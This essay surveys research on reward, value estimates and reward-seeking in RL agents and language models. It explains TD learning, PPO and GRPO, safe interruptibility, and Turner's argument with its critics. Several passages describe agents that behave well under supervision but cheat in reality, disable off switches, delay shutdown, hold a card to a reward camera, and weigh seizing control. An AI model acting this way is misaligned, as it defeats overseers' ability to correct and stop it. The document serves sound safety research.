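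Still, the argument is right that preventing tampering doesn't make an agent harmless. An agent that can't tamper has to earn its reward by acting in the world. If its reward function is badly wrong, it will use all its ability to bring about the wrong states.

### Giving the agent its reward

A related idea is for developers to supply the easy reward themselves. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that if a model learns to exploit flawed rewards in training, developers should make sure it does so from a simple desire to score well on the current task, and not from a more dangerous motive such as a desire for long-term power. When people later use the model, the developers tell it that it will get the maximum score for anything it does, as long as it doesn't behave dangerously. The desire to score well then gives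 the model no reason to prefer one safe action over another, so its other motives can determine which it chooses. This requires the model to believe the developers and to still have some good motives after training. Redwood Research also warns that making the desire for a high score more prominent might lead to more cheating during training.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers how far this would reduce the risk of a takeover. An AI that already gets nearly everything it wants has little to gain by seizing control, and it could lose what it has. It should therefore try only if it is about as confident of succeeding as it is that the developers will keep their promise. If it thinks they are 90 per cent likely to keep it, and it already gets 99 per cent of the reward it wants, it needs to be about 89 per cent sure of success. The scheme would not work indefinitely,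 because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be more confident that a takeover would succeed than that people would keep their promise.

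## How value estimates guide behaviour

A reward maximiser ranks its actions by their exact expected returns. A real agent has to learn those returns, and it receives the reward for an action only after taking it. When the chess agent chooses a move, it has only a prediction of the return, formed from the rewards for earlier moves. Each reward therefore influences only the choices that come after it.

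### Learning one prediction from the next

An agent can learn to predict by waiting until a run is over, adding up the rewards, and moving its estimate toward that total. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate during the run. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a drive of 30 minutes. After 25 minutes the commuter is still stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. A temporal-difference learner would immediately move the original estimate from 30 toward 50, while someone who learned only from finished journeys would have to get home before revising it.

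The update after each step is

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

Here $V(S_t)$ is the value estimate for the state the agent has just left, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate and a better one, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

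Suppose an agent moves from A to B and then from B to the end of the run. Only the second move gives a reward, which is 1. The value estimates for A and B start at 0, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first pass, the estimate for A stays at 0 because the move to B gives no reward and the estimate for B is still 0. The move from B then gives a reward of 1, so the estimate for B rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second pass, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises halfway to that target, reaching 0.225.

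| Passes completed | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent never gets a reward for moving from A to B, but it learns to value A at 0.9 because A leads to B.

Once the estimates have reached their limits, the error is zero, so the reward still arrives on every pass but no longer changes them. If the designers then remove the reward, the estimate for B drops to 0.5 after the first pass without it, while the estimate for A is still 0.9. The estimate for A begins to fall only on the next pass, so the agent keeps heading for the reward for a while after it has been removed.

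### Why only differences count

To choose between actions, an agent needs an estimate for each of them. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of the action is how much better this is than the value of the state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the agent in B can either go on to the end or wait for one step. Going on is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the agent gets the same reward one step later. If the agent's policy is to go on, B is worth 1, so going on has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of −0.1.

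The choice depends only on the gap of 0.1 between the two values. An agent that values the actions at 101 and 100.9 will choose the same one as an agent that values them at −7 and −7.1. The same holds for many agents that choose partly at random, because under a common rule the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. So a high value doesn't by itself lead an agent to choose an action. If every available action is worth 50, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

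For the same reason, an error that raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally is harmless, but even a small error can matter if it changes their order. An agent that values waiting at 1.1 will wait. It then returns to B having gained nothing, and its estimate for waiting falls. Overestimates tend to correct themselves in this way because they lead the agent to try the action. An agent that underestimates an action avoids it and may never discover the error.

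### A sealed lever

B now has a lever that would give a reward of 10 and end the run if it worked. But the designers have sealed it, so pulling it takes one step and does nothing.

A learner that knows only the results of its past actions usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but makes one choice in ten at random to keep exploring. It has occasionally pulled the lever and learned that this is worth 0.9, the same as waiting. A planner instead uses a model of what each action leads to, and calculates the returns from it. Its model includes the seal, so it also values pulling the lever at 0.9. Both agents continue to the end and receive the reward of 1.

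Then the seal fails. The learner's estimate for the lever stays at 0.9, so the learner behaves as before until it happens to pull the lever while exploring, which it does in about one of every 30 choices in B. That pull raises the estimate to 0.9 + 0.5 × (10 − 0.9) = 5.45. This is more than 1, so from then on the learner pulls the lever whenever it isn't exploring. If the designers had switched off exploration before the seal failed, the learner would have kept collecting 1 indefinitely.

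A planner that notices the broken seal pulls the lever at the first opportunity, although the lever has never given it any reward. It doesn't have to be sure that the seal has failed. If it gives failure a probability $p$, pulling the lever is worth $10p + 0.9(1-p)$, which is more than 1 when $p$ exceeds about 1.1 per cent.

The planner may also have a reason to break a seal that is still intact. If breaking it takes $n$ steps, the lever is worth $10 \times 0.9^n$ at the start, which is more than 1 for up to 21 steps. The learner could break the seal only by happening to take the right sequence of actions. A seal that is adequate against the learner may therefore fail to stop the planner.

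Most modern agents fall between these two cases. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, far more than any program can try, so Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s used a neural network to apply what it had learned from some positions to similar ones. A learner that generalises this way may put a high value on a lever it has never touched if it has pulled working levers elsewhere. A planner may evaluate the futures it predicts by learned preferences instead of predicted reward, in which case a working lever won't necessarily attract it.

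An agent also doesn't have to plan far ahead to go for the lever. AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, chooses its actions by exhaustively searching possible futures. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) define a variant, Self-AIXI, that searches only one step ahead. It picks the action with the highest current value estimate, which assumes that it will then act as it predicts from its past behaviour. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, its estimates improve too. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's under a condition they consider plausible. Self-AIXI still has a model of its environment, and if that model predicts a reward of 10 from the lever, one step of search is enough for it to choose the lever.

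### Which later actions the estimate assumes

Self-AIXI's estimate for an action depends on what it expects to do next, and this is true of action values in general. Two standard methods, Q-learning and SARSA, differ only on this point. After each step, both move $Q(S_t, A_t)$ toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a)$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$$

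Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best. SARSA uses the action the agent actually took next, even if that action was random.

In a standard textbook example, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, falling off gives −100, and one step in ten is random. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, so a random step occasionally sends the agent over. SARSA includes the effects of random steps in its value estimates and learns a longer path away from the edge. It collects more reward during training, although Q-learning's path would be best for an agent that made no random moves.

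An agent's value estimates become a safety matter when someone overrides its actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside a warehouse and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5. A robot that learns this will stay inside, although the designers wanted the boxes brought in. Another agent might learn to disable the operator's shutdown button.

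"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, during which the operator chooses the agent's actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

The proofs use a small example in which an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second place for a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, staying has a value of 1.8 and moving has a value of 2. But the operator may interrupt the agent in the second place, and the agent then loses that step's reward and is sent back. If this happens at least half the time, the value of moving falls below 1.75. SARSA learns values that include the interruptions, so it learns to avoid the second place. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, even when the operator has forced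 a different one, so it still values moving at 2.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and SARSA isn't. They also show that SARSA becomes safely interruptible if it is changed slightly to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The proofs assume a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, in which the agent keeps trying every action. Interruptions must therefore leave some room for exploration, although their probability may approach 1 over time.

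These results concern ignoring interruptions, which isn't always what an operator wants. If the operator switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### What the experiments found

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any situation where the action taken may differ from the one the agent chose. They compare Q-learning, ordinary SARSA, the repaired SARSA, and an evolution strategy. The evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn more reward, without estimating values.

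In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and a random swap sends it to the other one 10 per cent of the time. In simulation, the agent earns a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the same two actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

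Each method gave the same final policy in all 100 training runs. The last column below follows from the rules of the task.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Repaired SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
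| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and honestly completed the task in both places would average 1.8. None of the four methods produced one.

Q-learning and the repaired SARSA act as though the supervisor didn't exist. They still try to exploit the flaw after ten million steps of training, even though the supervisor stops them almost every time. Ordinary SARSA learns to expect a bad outcome from choosing reality and so avoids it, but it doesn't change how it acts once there. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt think the two methods with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

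They also ran all four methods on two small grids. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it on the way to its goal. In the other, it passes a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward if the agent drinks it but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and the repaired SARSA leave the off switch alone and drink the whisky, while ordinary SARSA and the evolution strategy disable the switch and avoid the whisky. A method that ignores changes to the agent's actions ignores them whether they come from a supervisor or from damage the agent has done to itself. Agents that ignore later changes to their reward function face the same trade-off. Designers can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and also avoid the whisky by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about it in the ordinary way. This isn't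 possible if the change depends on the agent's whole policy, as the supervisor's check does.

Training on reward doesn't necessarily produce a reward maximiser, even with unlimited practice in a tiny world. Q-learning converges to the policy that would earn the most if the world carried out every action the agent chose. When the world doesn't, Q-learning can settle permanently on a policy that earns −2.6 when 2.7 is available. The convergence guarantee applies to agents that keep a separate estimate for every action in every state, and it may not extend to neural networks. The evolution strategy's behaviour is a reason for caution about methods that adjust a policy directly by the reward it earns. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

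### When a means earns reward of its own

Designers can also confuse rewards with values before the agent starts learning. They often fit a reward function to people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that has wrongly inferred that she likes the taste will cook more vegetables.

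They show how much damage this can do in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 but which leads directly to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, and the worst is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, receiving −1 on every step.

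Suppose $M$ is 20 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full round then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people can see that it leads to the goal. Under this function, a full round earns 21, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, one move short of the goal. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for that state has the same effect.

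Marklund and colleagues describe a mixed-up reward function $\hat r$ as a blend of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ under the best policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The function may also be shifted or rescaled, which makes no difference to the agent. They prove that however small $\beta$ is, an agent that maximises $\hat r$ will get stuck this way if the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 6 per cent is enough.

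A common way of learning rewards can push $\beta$ to 1. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the value of the state in which each clip ends. If both clips consist of one move from the same starting state, the reward for that state cancels out, so people compare only the values of the two states that follow. With unlimited data of this kind, the learned function equals $V_*$ plus a constant. Longer clips give a blend of reward and value, and the agent still gets stuck.

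In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key. The learned function rewarded it for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and the agent's reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can't often return to the goal but can easily remain at some step on the way there. They imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive handwashing. Therapists begin by having a patient resist the urge for a minute or so and then gradually extend the time. If the learned reward function rewards those first short exercises, the AI may repeat them forever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. They apply the same reasoning to a system meant to shut itself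 down. If it earns reward for steps toward shutting down, it may delay the shutdown to keep taking them.

The result about learning from clips of single moves holds in any world with finitely many states, but the proof that the agent gets stuck covers only the three-state world. The researchers also doubt that real reward functions are such neat blends. Still, an agent with perfectly accurate value estimates and a reward function it cannot change can spend all its time on what was supposed to be a means to an end.

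The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state, and rewarding increases in value instead avoids it. This follows from Ng and colleagues' result about potentials. If each state's potential is its value, the reward for a move becomes, on average, the advantage of that move. The agent then gets credit only once for climbing the ladder, and waiting at the top earns a slightly negative reward. Marklund and colleagues note that Knox and others made the same point in 2024 about reward functions that turn out to be advantages. But Knox and others also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned function only approximated the advantage.

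### Value estimates in the training of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and there is often only a single reward, given for the finished answer. Developers usually don't discount this reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, which doesn't show which of the solution's thousands of tokens led to the result.

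Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the main method in early training on human feedback, uses a value model called a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final reward from any point in an answer. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 for a problem before the language model has written anything. A good first step raises the prediction to 0.6, a slip lowers it to 0.3, and the language model then recovers and gets the right answer, earning a reward of 1. The temporal-difference errors are +0.35, −0.3 and +0.7. Training can use these errors to make the first and last steps more likely and the slip less likely. In practice, it often blends each error with the later ones to rely less on the critic.

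Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares their rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and each correct answer is 0.75 above it. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about 1.7, though some versions skip this step. Every token in a correct answer gets the same number, so any slip in that answer becomes more likely along with the rest of it. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

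GRPO spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that the open-source community has since largely abandoned critics to save memory, keep the code simple, and avoid the critics' unreliable estimates. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) names QwQ-32B among the open reasoning models that adopted this style of training at scale.

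Researchers began to return to critics in 2025. The choice between PPO and GRPO matters more now that language models work on longer tasks, where generating many attempts at each one takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. With more attempts per update, GRPO caught up and sometimes overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic. This fits how a critic works. It reduces random noise in the updates but adds its own errors, and collecting more attempts averages out the noise but not the errors. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 attempts per update, the largest number tested, though these comparisons used only one training run per setting.

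*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics can distinguish between answers but fail to track how the value changes within an answer, which is the information they are supposed to add. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trace some of the instability in training to temporal-difference learning. When they trained a critic on targets that partly contained its own predictions, it soon fitted those targets almost perfectly, but the language model's training remained unstable. They instead train the critic on the final reward and limit its predictions to the range of possible rewards. In their tests on mathematics problems, this method matched or beat a group-based method while using one answer per problem instead of sixteen.

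Qi and colleagues also give the critic the reference answer, which the language model never receives. They can do this because they discard the critic after training.

"Guided by value" can therefore mean different things. A Q-learning agent uses its value estimates to choose every action, and without them it has no policy. In PPO, the critic affects only how training changes the language model. After training, the model produces each token without the critic. GRPO has no critic even during training. It uses the group's average reward as a rough estimate of the value of the prompt, but this average can't distinguish one point in an answer from another. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that the average reward of eight answers is a poor substitute for the values of all the states along the way.

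The finished model may still have value estimates of its own. Training may have led the network to represent internally how likely its current approach is to succeed. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that a value signal reaches the model even in training without a critic. Finding out whether a particular model contains such estimates, and whether they affect what it writes, requires examining the network itself, not just knowing how it was trained.

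A language model can also learn about a lever without pulling it, by reading the manual. If the manual states that the seal has failed and that pulling the lever gives a reward of 10, even a model trained without a critic has the information that led the planner to pull it. To act on that information as the planner did, the model would also have to select actions to get that reward.

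## Whether a trained agent wants reward or the things that earned it

Whether a language model pulls the lever after reading about the broken seal depends on what it wants, and its behavior before then won't reveal that. Suppose one copy of the model wants to finish its task and another wants the reward for finishing. While the seal holds, finishing the task is the only way to get the reward, so both copies behave the same way and receive the same rewards.

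Wanting a result, in this sense, means reliably picking the actions one expects to bring it about. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise uses an AI's motivations to predict its decisions, without claiming that the network has a part corresponding to each motivation.

An agent may also want neither the reward nor the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

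### Why training doesn't separate the two motives

Suppose an agent scores each plan by adding up two considerations:

$$V = w_T\,x_T + w_R\,x_R$$

Here $x_T$ is 1 if the agent expects the plan to accomplish the task, $x_R$ is 1 if it expects the plan to bring a reward, and each is otherwise 0. The weights $w_T$ and $w_R$ are how much the agent cares about the task and the reward. After every plan, training compares $V$ with the reward received, which is 1 or 0, and shifts each weight in proportion to the error times the corresponding $x$.

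While the task and the reward always come together, the agent's weights on the task and on reward shift by the same amount each time, until they add up to 1. An agent that starts with both at 0 ends with 0.5 on each. One that starts with 0.6 on the task and 0 on reward ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and one that starts with 0 on the task and 0.6 on reward ends with 0.2 and 0.8. All three now predict every reward exactly, so more training of the same kind changes nothing. They behave differently only if they must choose between doing the task without reward and pulling a lever that gives reward without the task. The second agent does the task, the third pulls the lever, and the first is indifferent.

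*The behavioral selection model* says that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected, but that the result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with. When two motives cause the same behaviour, only their initial likelihoods can determine which one emerges. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is just one of a family of motives that do equally well in training, and that there is no special reason to expect it over the others.

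Sealing the reward function doesn't guarantee this tie, because the function also has to be right. Suppose raters sometimes reward flattery that doesn't help with the task, and the agent can tell when they will do so. The agent with equal weights values flattery at 0.5 but receives 1, so $w_R$ goes up. It then overestimates the reward in ordinary cases, and both weights come down a little. The only weights that fit both kinds of case are 0 for the task and 1 for reward.

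Nothing pushes the agent away from wanting reward as long as it predicts its rewards correctly. Training compares $V$ with the reward itself, so judging a plan by whether it will bring a reward never misleads the agent, as judging it by whether it will accomplish the task sometimes does.

### An agent that guesses what its reward stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) build an argument on this asymmetry. They consider an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

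The agent can hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera reads. As with the typed and stored rewards in BoMAI's sealed room, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed so far. They predict different rewards if the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will then be 1, because the equipment sets it from what the camera reads. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the message itself was the goal.

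A rational agent doesn't need to be confident in the camera hypothesis to try the card. Suppose the box usually shows 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so honest work is worth 3. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card is worth 10, a gain of 7. If it is wrong, the agent wastes one step and loses 0.3 in reward. The test is therefore worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 4 per cent. If the test confirms the hypothesis, the agent keeps the card in place permanently and stops anyone from removing it.

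This assumes that the agent can think of both hypotheses, can weigh what it could learn against what it would give up to learn it, and has no strong built-in preference for the box. The agent must also give up little by running the test. Some way of intervening must exist, which Cohen and colleagues think likely for any agent with a rich enough choice of actions, and the agent must be able to overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that a simple system's choice of actions is too limited, but that internet access might give an advanced system a rich enough one.

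If no intervention is possible, the agent doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true, since it would do the same work under either. But it may still hold the camera hypothesis, and would act on it if the seal failed. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

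The argument above is about an agent that chooses its actions by the reward it predicts. It shows which prediction such an agent would arrive at, but assumes that the prediction motivates the agent.

### Turner's argument, premise by premise

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training does not usually produce reward optimisers. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward. An agent can meet this definition without having an explicit idea of reward.

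Turner starts by observing that reward in a training program changes the network after an action, making similar actions more or less likely in similar situations. The word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys and would like more of, so Turner proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater".

The next premise is that how reward changes the network depends on what the network was computing when the reward came. In one example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network was recognising trash and moving an arm, not representing the button, so the training strengthens the computations for those two tasks. If the robot might have been thinking about the button, Turner asks, why not expect a robot in a blue room to think that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and to end up caring about the walls?

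Suppose the idea of reward is only faintly active during training, so that $x_R$ is 0.1 when $x_T$ is 1. Starting from 0, the weights settle at about 0.99 for the task and 0.1 for reward. If the agent later understands reward fully, it will still care ten times as much about the task as about reward.

Theorems that an algorithm converges to the policy with the most reward assume that the agent explores by trying everything often enough. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A person's brain may find cocaine extremely rewarding, but if the cocaine is on the other side of the world, nothing about how the brain learns forces that person to go and get it.

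By the time the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it already cares about trash. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. It judges that change by its current goals, so it leaves the button alone.

Turner also disputes the argument that because training selects agents for high reward, it should produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

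Turner allows for exceptions to this conclusion, and expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, though secondarily. A robot that hits the button by accident early on would learn to hit it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what the button does. Turner therefore relies on the reward being sealed for a while, and claims that the seal matters less later.

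### The objections

The weakest step in Turner's argument is the claim that selecting for reward doesn't favour agents that pursue reward over agents that pursue the task. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by picking the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will move it toward pursuing reward over time. The two approaches would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition.

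Lukas Finnveden adds that the condition is least plausible for systems that learn from people's ratings. Such a system can almost always do slightly better by considering which answer the rater will like most. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like the brain, replies that training doesn't always select the network that earns slightly more reward. For instance, training methods often include a penalty that favours some networks over others, and this could outweigh a small difference in reward.

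Christiano seems right about ratings, and Turner's answer about red objects doesn't help there, because a red object that is sometimes missing when the reward arrives is a worse guide than the reward. How fast this selection works is less clear. An agent gains nothing by thinking about its grader if the grader errs once in ten thousand cases and the agent can't foresee the errors.

Other critics find the argument correct but overstated. Richard Ngo thinks fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner supposes. Chris van Merwijk says that the main point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which van Merwijk co-wrote, and that the rest is a dispute over whether to call reward an "objective". Turner answers that people who say they know the point still reason as if they didn't.

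Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, objects that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. This is clearly true of some, such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games. It learns to predict rewards and, like the planner with the broken seal, picks the moves with the highest predicted return. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world, such as PPO. He conceded a good deal by doing so, since a policy trained this way may itself learn to plan, though it need not plan for reward.

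### Planning by a learned value function

Byrnes's account fills this gap by covering agents that do have a model of the world and use it to plan. Byrnes counts people among them. The agent thinks of a plan, uses its model to predict what would happen, and uses a learned value function to rate how appealing the prediction is. If it is appealing enough, the agent acts. Any reward arrives only after that, and it corrects the value function through something like the temporal-difference update.

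The agent therefore never uses the reward function to evaluate a plan in advance. It may know that pulling a lever would give it a reward of 10 and still not pull it, because its value function assigns little value to the thought of receiving 10. MuZero, by contrast, adds up the predicted rewards themselves.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Byrnes says that after a few successes such an agent might like the idea of completing the task, the idea of reward, or both to different extents, and that it is hard to predict which. Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

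If an agent likes both reward and the things that earned it, its pull toward wireheading can be weak or strong. Byrnes calls the pull weak if the agent likes the idea of getting reward, other things being equal, and strong if it would give up everything else for reward. With weights of 0.99 on the task and 0.1 on reward, an agent that has to choose will do its task and ignore the lever. But if it can use the lever after finishing the task, the weak pull is enough to make it do so.

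A weak attraction to reward can also become strong. Suppose the agent pulls the lever once and receives 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight on reward rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 × (10 − 0.1) = 1.09, which is more than the weight on the task, so the agent prefers the lever from then on. An agent that predicts this change and evaluates it using its current weights has a good reason never to pull the lever.

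### People who decline addictive drugs

Many people believe that heroin would feel extraordinarily good but decline it, partly because they know it would harm the other things they care about. Turner and Byrnes both take this as evidence that an agent can learn from reward and understand it without pursuing it.

The commenter jacob_cannell argues that an agent able to foresee how a reward will change it would also foresee the reward, and would pursue it unless something else weighed against it. Cannell thinks people do have something that weighs against it, because their long-term planning mostly aims at keeping their options open. Turner replies that people recognised vices as traps and learned to avoid them long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

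The comparison with heroin is imperfect in ways that favour the view that trained agents want reward. A person can decide whether to try heroin, but a network in training usually doesn't decide what to explore. The training program draws the network's actions partly at random, over a huge number of attempts, and strengthens whatever earned reward. If a lever is within reach, the network may well pull it before it has any goals to protect. Turner also grants in a footnote that most people, offered pleasure without pizza or pizza without pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the same as reward, which Turner doubts, this choice would define a reward optimiser.

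The dispute came up again in 2025, when David Silver and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the reward function over time. Silver and Sutton argue that people can then correct mistakes by changing the reward function when they see things going wrong.

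Byrnes answered that their plan has an unsolved alignment problem, because a capable agent would expect the correction and work to prevent it. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about how reward-seeking emerges, describes two things the fitness agent might do. It could take over its own reward signal and kill anyone who might interfere. Or it could leave the signal alone, force the user to exercise endlessly, and prevent the user from switching it off. The second agent is what one would expect from Turner's argument if training went badly, because it wants the measurements that earned reward rather than reward itself.

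### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's essay mentions a possible exception but doesn't pursue it. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens the skills it requires, but all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't. Let $p$ be the share that does, and $\Delta$ the extra reward these attempts earn on average. A method that follows the gradient of expected reward then raises the log-odds of such reasoning at a rate proportional to

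$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If $p$ starts at one in a thousand and $\Delta$ is 0.2, this is only 0.0002. Meanwhile, the direct approach gets nearly all the practice. It may well improve until $\Delta$ is zero, and then reward-seeking stops spreading.

The small pushes add up across environments. If there are 100 environments and a push in one carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength, the combined push is about eleven times as strong. The direct skills may carry over too, but a trick for solving one maze helps little with writing a sonnet. In the model's simulations, more variety leads to more reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average at the start and carries over at least as well as the direct skills do. Multiplying the number of environments by some fixed factor makes up for a tenfold lower starting value of $p$.

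The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the attempts that reason about reward. One commenter suspects that reward-seeking may just rely on direct skill and add nothing to it, in which case an agent would do better to develop the skill and skip the extra reasoning. Another points out that arithmetic also carries over from task to task.

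Varied training counts against the agent wanting something like Turner's red object, because most environments don't have one. The more serious difficulty is that varied training doesn't by itself favour reward over doing what the user intended, since both are present in every environment. It can favour reward only if the reward departs from the user's intention somewhere, as in Christiano's objection.

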